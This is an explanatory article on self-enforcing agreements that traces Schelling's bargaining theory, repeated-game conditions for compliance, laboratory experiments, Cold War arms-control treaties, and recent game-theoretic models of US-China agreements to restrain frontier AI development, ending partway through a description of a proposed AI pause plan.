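# Self-enforcing agreements, from Schelling's bargaining theory to proposed AI treaties

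## Schelling's argument and the conditions for a deal to hold

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep if the others keep it, without a court or other outside enforcer. Governments depend on such agreements more than individuals do, because no higher authority can compel a great power to honour a treaty. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) worked out much of the reasoning in the 1950s and 1960s with nuclear weapons in mind, and people who now propose treaties to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on it. The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

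### Promises without a court

Schelling stated the problem in "The Promise", a few pages of *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that he reprinted in chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He begins by noting that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A firm that nobody can sue will have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract, because its promises aren't binding. Schelling writes that parties need a binding promise "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". For example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him. Both would gain, but they may find no way to make the oath binding.

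Two hostile governments are in much the same position. Schelling wrote in chapter 5 of the book that enforcement requires some authority that can punish and some way to tell whether punishment is due. The disarmament talks of the 1950s had trouble with both. The only punishment a government could count on was the one it could inflict itself, by denouncing the agreement.

Some of Schelling's remedies remove the temptation to break the deal. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to wreck it. Firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets may have to redesign their products so that they would not sell there. Rulers once exchanged hostages. Schelling proposed, half seriously, that every American five-year-old attend kindergarten in Russia, with each class arriving before the last one left, so that no American government would start a nuclear war against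 Russia. He was less sure that this would convince the Russians, since a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court cannot prove that he is fond of her. He also saw that two countries that give up defending their cities have in effect exchanged hostages without moving anyone. Partners in crime similarly make it unattractive to act alone when they tear the treasure map in half, or when one carries the gun and the other the ammunition.

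Often a party cannot see whether the other has kept its word. Schelling advised tying the bargain to something visible, even if it is not what anyone cares about. A politician who buys votes in a secret ballot cannot check the ballots, so he pays only if he wins. An employer who cannot watch the storeroom treats a stated loss of inventory as theft. Such rules will sometimes penalise the honest and miss the guilty, but both sides can tell when the condition has been met.

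Many agreements hold, on Schelling's account, only because each side expects future dealings with the other and sees that cheating would destroy later opportunities "whose value outweighs the momentary gain from cheating". Parties with no further business ahead can create some by dividing their deal into smaller steps. Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Each foresees that if it pays first, the other can keep its million, so neither pays. If they divide the million into, say, a hundred gifts of $10,000, a party whose partner fails to pay can stop at once, having lost $10,000 at most. The first gift is also much less of a gamble, because both can see that good faith will bring ninety-nine more.

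The scheme has a weakness at its end, which Schelling does not discuss in this passage. Nothing follows the hundredth gift, so a party gains by withholding it. If both parties know this in advance, neither has a reason to give the ninety-ninth gift, and the same reasoning, strictly applied, rules out every earlier gift too. In practice the last gift is small, and a party that expects other dealings with its partner has a reason to give it. Mathematical models of repeated agreements avoid the problem by assuming that nobody knows which round will be the last.

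### Collaboration between potential enemies

Schelling applied these ideas to military policy in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that *Daedalus* published in 1960 and reprinted in 2005. He complained that officials still thought of arms policy as a matter of having more weapons or fewer, with total disarmament as the end point. He proposed the broader idea of "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely or less violent. The United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose from a false alarm, and both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage. This collaboration did not require trust, and Schelling suspected that pretending to trust each other would keep the two sides from seeing their shared interest clearly.

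His main example was a pause in nuclear testing that both governments were observing with no signed agreement and no right of inspection. Schelling argued that the pause rested on the expectation that each would abstain only if the other did, and that a treaty would have rested on the same expectation. He also noted that, without a signed agreement, patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines and neither side jammed the other's military communications. Such restraints have to be simple, because two governments can settle on "no tests" without drafting anything but are unlikely to arrive separately at the same list of permitted yields and altitudes. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that such collaboration should aim to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it came, and cut the cost of preparing for it.

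Critics replied that the Soviet Union broke its treaties. Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, took up the objection in the same special issue, Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960). He conceded the record, which included Soviet attacks on Poland and the Baltic states in breach of nonaggression pacts, and based his argument on distrust. Because the Soviet Union would follow its own interests, he reasoned, negotiators should devise measures that made compliance serve those interests better than evasion. Inspection could therefore work without being foolproof, as long as a potential cheat believed the odds of discovery were too high to justify the attempt, given what he stood to gain from cheating and lose if caught.

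### Telser's definition

Schelling's word in "The Promise" is "enforceable", and it is uncertain who first used "self-enforcing" in the present sense. The economists MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), writing on employment contracts, credit the mathematician Robert Aumann with the insight, in 1974, that the equilibrium points of a game are self-enforcing agreements. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* dates the core elements of the underlying mathematics to game theorists' work in the late 1950s.

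The Chicago economist Lester Telser gave the term "self-enforcing agreement" an exact meaning in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980). Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and it stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. No outsider looks for violations, assesses damages or imposes penalties. In a later chapter of the same title, Telser (1987) added that the victim's only recourse is to end the agreement once he discovers the violation.

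### Why one round fails and many can work

Suppose two rivals have agreed on a limit, and each can keep to it or cheat. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| | The other keeps the deal | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **This party keeps the deal** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **This party cheats** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

A party receives a payoff of C when both sides keep the deal, T when it alone cheats undetected, R when both race, and S when it alone keeps the deal. Because T > C > R > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both keep the deal than if they both race. Schelling drew the same game as a graph, with players named North and East, to show the purpose of a promise.

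In a single round with no monitoring, a party whose rival keeps the deal gets 3.2 by cheating and 2.5 by keeping it. If the rival cheats, the party gets 1.0 by cheating and 0.6 by keeping the deal. Cheating is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both cheat and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by keeping the deal. Talking beforehand does not help, because each party still gains by breaking its promise.

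Now let the round repeat, with no known end, and let each party see after every round what the other did. Both follow a simple rule: keep the deal until someone cheats, then race for good. Let d be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. It reflects impatience and also any chance that the relationship will end for other reasons. Keeping the deal for ever is worth

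C + dC + d²C + … = C/(1 − d).

Cheating now brings T once and R in every period afterwards:

T + dR/(1 − d).

The deal holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives C ≥ (1 − d)T + dR, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

A party that values next period's payoff at a third of this period's or more will keep the deal. Telser's test gives the same threshold. Cheating gains 0.7 now, while continuing is worth 1.5 more than racing in every later period. At a discount factor of d = 0.32, those later gains are also worth 0.7 today.

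This calculation shows why Schelling's instalments work. An impatient party that weighs next year at 0.30 of this year falls just short of the 0.32 threshold, so it cheats when rounds are yearly. If the two sides can observe each other monthly and respond within the month, the relevant weight is the one it gives to next month, about 0.90 (the twelfth root of 0.30), and the deal holds easily. The island and the hostages work by lowering T instead.

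A high discount factor makes a deal easier to enforce but can delay agreement on it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon modelled states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. The more the future matters, the more each state gains by holding out for better terms, because it will live with those terms for a long time.

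### How likely detection has to be

So far each party has seen everything. Go back to a single round and suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough that the other side responds and the cheater falls back to R. Otherwise the cheater collects T. Cheating does not pay if

qR + (1 − q)T ≤ C, which means q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) ≈ 0.32.

The ratio is the same as before because the cheater's payoff is again a weighted average of T and R. The chance of detection now determines the weight on R, as patience did in the repeated game.

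Repeated hidden cheating is the more realistic case. Let p be the chance that one period's cheating comes to light, after which both race for good. A period of cheating gains T − C. With probability p it also costs C − R in every later period, a loss whose present value is d(C − R)/(1 − d). A party keeps the deal if the gain does not exceed the expected loss:

T − C ≤ p × d(C − R)/(1 − d), or p ≥ (1 − d)(T − C)/(d(C − R)).

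When d = 0.9, the threshold is 0.07/1.35, or about 5 per cent per period. It is the same for a party that means to cheat once and for one that means to cheat until caught, because the second faces the same choice each period. Less patient parties need closer monitoring, with a threshold of 20 per cent at d = 0.7 and 47 per cent at d = 0.5. When detection is certain (p = 1), the formula reduces to d ≥ 0.32.

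Five per cent is low, which supports Bowie's view that imperfect inspection can be enough. But a detection rate that is high enough to deter cheating offers no protection if deterrence fails. A party that cheated anyway would go unnoticed for about nineteen periods on average, while its partner collected 0.6 a period. The calculation also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest party. If they wrongly accuse one in 2 per cent of periods, and the deal collapses each time, keeping the deal is worth less, and the required chance of detection rises to about 8 per cent.

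### When the threat to resume racing is believable

All these results depend on each party being deterred from cheating by the belief that the other would respond by racing again. Schelling distinguished a "threat", a declaration that one will do something one would rather not do when the time comes, from a "warning", a declaration that one will do what one would then want to do anyway. With R above S, declaring a return to racing is a warning. The victim gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back alone, so the other party can believe it will race without any special commitment.

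Suppose instead that a race between the two is so dangerous that R drops to 0.4. The victim now does better to hold back, and the cheater knows it. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs chicken. A government in the victim's position would have to commit in advance to punishing the cheater, for instance by handing the decision to someone with a motive to do so. The cheater must believe the punishment will come, but Schelling insisted that it need not hurt the cheater more than the punisher.

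The threat to race "for good" may also be hard to believe, because once the cheating is over, both sides would gain by forgiving it and going back from 1.0 to 2.5. A cheat who expects forgiveness has less to fear. With these payoffs, the punishment can be much shorter. If open cheating brings one period of mutual racing and then a return to the deal, the cheater gains 0.7 and loses 1.5 a period later, so any discount factor above 0.47 is enough to deter it. A short punishment is easier to believe in than a permanent one, though both sides would still be tempted to skip it.

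### Greed and fear

Some arms races are assurance games, also called stag hunts, rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and cheats only out of fear that the other will cheat. If T, the payoff for cheating on a partner that keeps the deal, falls from 3.2 to 2.0 and the other payoffs stay the same, a party does better by keeping the deal with such a partner than by cheating. It will keep the deal if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least 44 per cent. Below that, it will cheat to avoid the risk of getting 0.6, the payoff for keeping the deal when the rival cheats.

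Schelling's Daedalus essay gives an example in which each side feels safe as long as the other never has more than twice as many missiles. If each knows what the other has and is building, both can stop at a modest level. If neither knows, both may build without limit, though neither wanted superiority. Information alone can end such a race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only by making punishment possible. Whether information is enough therefore depends largely on whether T exceeds C for the governments concerned. This is hard to establish from outside, because a government that plans to cheat has good reason to present itself as merely afraid.

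### Where the logic gives out

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each party expects the other to race in every period, a party that shows restraint gets 0.6 instead of 1.0 and never makes up the loss, so mutual cheating is still an equilibrium at any discount factor. Game theorists have known since the 1950s that repeated games have a great many equilibria, a result they call the folk theorem, and the payoffs do not determine which one the players will reach. Schelling suggested starting with small bargains for "practice", so that each side can show that it understands the value of good faith. The political scientist Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) introduced a collection whose contributors pursued a similar idea, looking for simple strategies by which states could restructure a situation until it had an equilibrium that benefits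 them all.

The other, more serious difficulty is that every derivation for the repeated game assumes the victim can still respond after it discovers the cheating. A breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit, may leave it no chance to do so. If a successful breakout gives the cheater T in every period from then on, breaking out is worth T/(1 − d) and keeping the deal is worth C/(1 − d). Since T exceeds C, no amount of patience makes the deal hold. Only detection within the response window, while the victim can still respond effectively, can do that. If inspectors catch a breakout in time with probability q, and both sides then race for good, q must again be at least 32 per cent for each attempt, whereas 5 per cent per period was enough before. If winning for good is worth 10 a period, the required probability rises to 83 per cent.

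According to the economic historian Alexander Field's *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014), the mathematician John von Neumann saw the nuclear confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides would play only once, and concluded that the United States should attack immediately. Neither side attacked, and Field infers that deterrence worked because people are not the purely rational, self-regarding players that the theory assumes. *Explaining the Long Peace*, a reply to Field, offers a game-theoretic account in which fully rational players also refrain from attacking. Both explanations predict the peace, so the peace is not evidence for one over the other. Von Neumann's conclusion depends on some chance that a first strike would cripple the enemy's ability or will to retaliate, because striking first no longer earns the temptation payoff, T, if retaliation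 is certain.

Schelling thought that deep disarmament could make this problem worse. In a world with few weapons, he argued, a small hidden stock gives a large advantage, so cheating matters more as the agreed limit falls. He also saw that a country close to an unbeatable weapon might have reason to renounce it unilaterally, if it could do so believably, because a desperate rival might otherwise strike while it still could.

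## Laboratory experiments and the arms-control record

Economists test the repeated-game condition by paying people to play prisoner's dilemmas on linked computers. After each round the computer ends the game with a fixed probability that the players know, so the chance of another round serves as the discount factor. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled the raw data from 15 papers, including some one-round games for comparison. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Each pair stayed together for the whole game, and each player saw exactly what the other had done.

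### Whether people keep deals that could hold

The earliest results were discouraging. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 per cent in 1978, the share of players who opened by cooperating rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. Their subjects had little chance to learn because they played only one repeated game under each condition. Later experimenters let people play many games in a row, usually with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the later data to estimate how often players facing Roth and Murnighan's payoffs would open by cooperating.

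| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

A longer expected future adds 13 percentage points to cooperation among beginners and 61 points among people playing their fifteenth game.

People also cooperate more when the chance of another round is high enough, given the payoffs, for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In the seventh game, they opened by cooperating 49 per cent of the time when it was above this threshold and 14 per cent of the time when it was not. Still, about half of them cheated at once in games where a deal could have held. Even with a 90 per cent chance of another round, well above the threshold for every set of payoffs tried, cooperation ranged from 30 to 87 per cent depending on the payoffs.

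One reason is that the threshold, d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R), leaves out S, the payoff for keeping the deal alone. It assumes that the other party will start by cooperating. Real players cannot be sure of that, and they cooperated less when being the only one to cooperate cost more. Let b be the chance that the other party keeps the deal until someone cheats, and suppose that otherwise it always cheats. Keeping the deal is then worthwhile if

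b × [C/(1 − d) − T − dR/(1 − d)] ≥ (1 − b)(R − S).

The left side is the expected gain from a lasting deal, and the right side is the expected loss from being cheated in the first round. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier, a party whose discount factor is 0.35, just above the bare threshold, must be at least 79 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate. At 0.5 it must be 33 per cent sure, and at 0.9 only 3 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where the required confidence was low. By the fifteenth game, players made cooperative opening choices 63 per cent of the time where they needed to be no more than 50 per cent sure, and 20 per cent of the time elsewhere.

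The players mostly behaved as the theory assumes. Most of them always cheated, cooperated until the first cheat and then never again, or copied their partner's last move. Altruism, patience and gender had no consistent effect on cooperation in games where it could be an equilibrium. When one team asked people why they cooperated, most said they wanted the most points in the long run. When players knew which round was the last, cooperation in that round fell close to zero. A sceptic would expect the same of the hundredth and last gift in Schelling's Red Cross example.

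### When the signals are wrong

Governments rarely see each other's conduct as clearly as these players did. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) kept the expected payoffs and the 90 per cent chance of another round fixed and varied only what players could see. One group of their 206 subjects saw the partner's choice exactly. A second saw a signal that was wrong one time in ten, and each partner also knew what the other had seen. A third saw equally unreliable signals, but neither partner knew what the other had seen.

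With signals this poor, there is a 19 per cent chance in every round that at least one of two honest players will appear to have cheated. If the first bad signal ended cooperation for good, they would collect only 37 per cent of the gain that full cooperation offers. Yet most players still opened by cooperating. In the last four games of a session, 65 per cent did so when they could see each other's choices, 73 per cent when both saw the same unreliable signals, and 61 per cent when the signals were private.

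People managed this by being slower to punish, and many retaliated only after two or three bad signals in a row. In the published version of their paper, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes of strategy reduce the damage from noise. An arms agreement might survive false alarms in the same way, and the earlier calculation was too harsh in assuming that one wrong accusation would end the deal. The drawback is that a patient victim also lets a real cheat go unpunished for a round or two.

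Other experiments are less encouraging. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe one with just 16 subjects, in which the experimenters occasionally replaced a player's payoff with a bad one. Players cooperated in 68 per cent of their choices if they learned afterwards which payoffs had been altered, and in 21 per cent if they did not. In another experiment, players changed partners every round within groups of six or fourteen and could not identify who had cheated whom. Cooperation fell to roughly the level expected in a single-round game, which is a bad sign for any agreement with many parties and no way to trace a breach.

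### Six cents and a country's security

Subjects in the monitoring experiment earned $33 on average for a session of about an hour and forty minutes. Cheating a cooperative partner earned a subject eight extra points, worth 6 cents in most sessions. Nobody knows whether people who pass up 6 cents would also pass up a lasting military advantage. Most subjects were students, and when one team ran a similar game with university staff, the staff cooperated less.

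A bigger problem is that the encouraging results come from people who had already played several games under the same rules. Governments negotiating over a new weapon are closer to the players in the first column of the table, for whom a longer future made little difference. Players in the experiments also know the payoffs and the chance that the game will continue, which governments have to guess. And a player who has been cheated can hit back in the next round if there is one, so none of the experiments test whether a deal can survive the possibility of a breakout.

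### Three inspections or seven

Arms-control negotiations have higher stakes than laboratory experiments. In August 1960, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States had suggested 20. Moscow withdrew the offer the next year, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, but would allow two or three at most. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven.

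Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. But neither number, three or seven, came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay that draws lessons for AI inspections. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year, one of them is a test, and inspectors choose sites at random. They would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test in three visits and a 14 per cent chance in seven. With the illustrative payoffs, a party with a discount factor of 0.9 is deterred by a detection probability of about 5 per cent, so three visits would be enough. A party with a discount factor of 0.7 is deterred only at 20 per cent, so even seven would be too few.

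On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections. In a telegram quoted in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American negotiator Averell Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing" and that the two Western governments would accept a ban on nuclear tests in three environments without inspection. Ten days later the parties agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

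Governments had little reason to cheat on this narrower treaty. Other countries can detect fallout from atmospheric tests without entering the tester's territory, and governments could still test legally underground. Both superpowers did, and the National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground tests routine. France and China went on testing in the atmosphere, but Washington and Moscow did not resume. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did much less to slow weapons development, because it left out underground tests, which a government might have wanted to hide.

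### The ABM Treaty

Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems shoot down incoming warheads. The treaty that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 limited each side to two ABM bases, later reduced to one, which left nearly all of both countries exposed. At least the treaty's supporters in the State Department intended this. A country that cannot shield its cities has good reason not to strike first, and its rival has less reason to build extra missiles to get through a shield.

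*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought America would eventually build much better missile defences than the Soviet Union. They wanted twelve bases, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, which went ahead only on the vice-president's casting vote. Laird and Packard then backed a tight limit on defences, because it would hold the Soviet Union to what Congress was likely to pay for. They also secured the right to continue research and a clause allowing either side to leave the treaty if its "supreme interests" required it.

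Secret cheating was unattractive because a nationwide defence needs large radars and many launch sites, which take years to build and are visible to satellites, so the other side would have had time to add missiles. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American intelligence spotted it in 1983, before it could operate, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

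The United States left the treaty openly. By the late 1990s many in Washington believed that the technology was ready for serious testing, and they worried about small missile arsenals in countries such as North Korea. Bill Clinton's administration asked Russia to amend the treaty, Russia refused, and in December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. In the terms used earlier, the American government had come to prefer R, where both sides are free to build, to C, where both are restrained. Once a government has that preference, the threat to end the agreement no longer deters it, so neither patience nor better inspection can save the agreement.

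### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign it, but soon afterwards expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

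Discovery was unlikely because, as Daley observes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Satellite photographs work well for missile silos but are little help with biological weapons. Discovery would also have done the Soviet Union little harm. Governments take complaints to the United Nations Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and had no wish to resume its program. In the formula for repeated hidden cheating, a cheat who is caught loses C − R in every later period. For the Soviet Union that loss was close to zero, so no detection rate would have been high enough to deter cheating.

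It is harder to say whether greed or fear drove the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after emigrating that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too. If his superiors believed the same, credible inspections of American laboratories might have helped. Daley attributes the failure of later negotiations on an inspection system partly to disagreements over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

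### The end of New START and Schelling's second thoughts

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, six times what Khrushchev had offered. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. This promise resembles the unsigned test pause that Schelling admired. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two sides can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, so their estimates become less certain the longer they go without inspections.

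Schelling had grown pessimistic forty years earlier. In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, Winter 1985/86), he treated the ABM Treaty as the high point of about fifteen years of progress. He argued that negotiators had since shifted their focus from the character of weapons, including whether they rewarded striking first, to the number of weapons. He also complained that the talks were becoming a reason to buy missiles, because governments wanted to show they could match their rivals in every category.

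Schelling's essay appeared at a bad time for arms control. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), hawks in Ronald Reagan's administration were compiling lists of Soviet treaty violations to block new accords, and almost everybody was surprised in 1987 when Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis credited this success less to intellectual ingenuity than to changes inside the Soviet Union, pointing out that obstacles which were enormous under Brezhnev had vanished under Gorbachev. If he is right, the main cause lay outside Schelling's theory, which does little to explain why governments' goals change.

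### Why governments sign so few

Khrushchev's complaint about spies may have been sincere. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), model a state that can arm in secret and a rival that can attack it or demand concessions. If the state allows monitoring, the rival is more likely to notice it arming but also learns things that would help in a war. They prove that, without a deal, the state stays closed even when everybody knows that it is arming, because openness would still hurt its chances in a war.

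An arms deal can hold without inspections if a state's rival can detect arming well enough from outside. Otherwise the state has to admit inspectors, and the deal holds only if the rival prefers keeping it to exploiting what it has learned. Suppose the two sides have benefits of 100 a year to divide, and the state will arm unless it gets at least 45. Before inspections, the rival could get 40 by fighting, so there is a division both would accept, but the rival cannot check that the state is keeping the deal. After inspections, the rival could get 60 by fighting. The two sides then need at least 105 in total, so no division will satisfy both.

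This trade-off fits the cases well. The 1963 and 1972 treaties covered things outsiders could see, unlike the biological convention. But Coe and Vaynman drew heavily on Cold War negotiations for evidence, so the fit is not an independent test. New START shows that the trade-off can shift. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile whose location is already known without revealing much, and submarines at sea remain hidden.

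Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* offers an explanation that does not depend on spying, which is that each side holds out for better terms. Both sides would prefer many possible versions of a treaty to no treaty, and each hides the least it would accept. Suppose a party can have a deal worth 2.4 a year now, or race for a year at 1.0 and then get 2.6 a year because its rival gives way. With a discount factor of 0.5, it should sign now. Above 0.875 it should wait, and at 0.99 it would gain by holding out for up to 13 years. Fearon argues that his model explains the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that look only at enforcement.

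The dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven could fit either explanation. A government that feared espionage would have refused to go above three, and so would one that expected the Americans to keep lowering their demand, as they had from 20. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. That disagreement would have given Moscow some reason to wait.

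### Treaties that governments expected to keep

Major arms agreements between rival great powers are few, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of inspection or patience as an experimenter can. The sample is also skewed, because governments mainly sign agreements they already expect to keep. The 1963 treaty left both sides free to go on testing, and the ABM Treaty stopped the Pentagon from building bases that Congress was unlikely to fund. Maurer notes that some critics think arms negotiations merely ratify the existing balance of forces.

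A good record of compliance with such treaties is therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave under one that required it to give up something it badly wanted. Governments refused to sign most of the deals that would provide better evidence, such as a complete test ban in 1963. The record may also overstate compliance, since it includes only breaches that somebody discovered. The Soviet biological programme ran for well over a decade before a defector revealed its size.

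## Models of agreements to restrain AI development

The United States and China have not signed a treaty to limit frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), so there is no record of compliance to study. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. The evidence on whether a broader deal could hold comes from a few mathematical models, most of them very recent. The models differ on whether the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

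### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. In the model, one of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace people in most economic and military tasks. The country that builds it gets A and the other gets B. Each has an even chance of building it if both go at the same pace, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates succeeds with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for disasters such as war or losing control of the AI.

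A country that cheats on a restrained partner raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but incurs a loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and an assurance game if it is smaller. Suppose winning is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B), and the slower country has a 20 per cent chance of winning (x). Cheating then adds 2.4 to the expected prize. If c = 2, both countries race and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had been restrained. If c = 3, each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained.

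In this model, a country always does better to race if its rival is racing, however large c is. Once one country races, both suffer the full loss c, so a country that holds back alone falls behind without becoming any safer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), drops that assumption. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists agree that it can be built safely. In their model, the danger depends on who wins. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and a winner that paused has none. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries lose an amount L, which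 can be greater than 1.

Take two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) where a small edge in speed counts for a lot. Racing against a country that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Cost of losing control (L) | What each country prefers |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | To race, whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | To pause if the other pauses, and race if it races |
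| Above 8.9 | To pause, whatever the other does |

The outcome in the last row has no counterpart in RAND's model. It arises because a country that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, nobody loses control. When the countries are unequal, the laggard is harder to restrain. If the leader would win nine times in ten at equal speed, then the leader pauses and the laggard races for any L between about 1.0 and 3.7.

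These thresholds are based on the assumptions that a pause removes all risk of losing control and that neither country loses anything by waiting. In the equations, one country still ends up with a safe superintelligence after a pause. If a pause left a 5 per cent chance of losing control and racing gave the same head start, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.7.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of L are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024, but these are better evidence of what researchers and voters fear than of what governments would give up. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the same team accepts that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain from racing.

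### Whether repetition helps

RAND's report also includes a repeated version of the game, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end play. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent a round, cheating brings no other benefit, and both countries accelerate for good after a breach. A country then gains from cheating only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so the temptation in the example falls from 2.4 to 0.24. A cost of c = 2, too small to prevent a race in the single-round game, is now more than enough. But in the model the cheat's lead disappears after one round, whereas in practice it would probably last.

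*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, reaches a gloomier result. In Root's single-round game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. "Wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the option of striking first make the competition worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, contrary to the usual result. The outlook improves only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. These could make cooperation worthwhile, much as a high L does for Roussel and colleagues.

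### Gan's model of a pause

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes Plan A, under which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute and admits inspectors, who count chips, audit data centres and check that training runs take place only in audited clusters.

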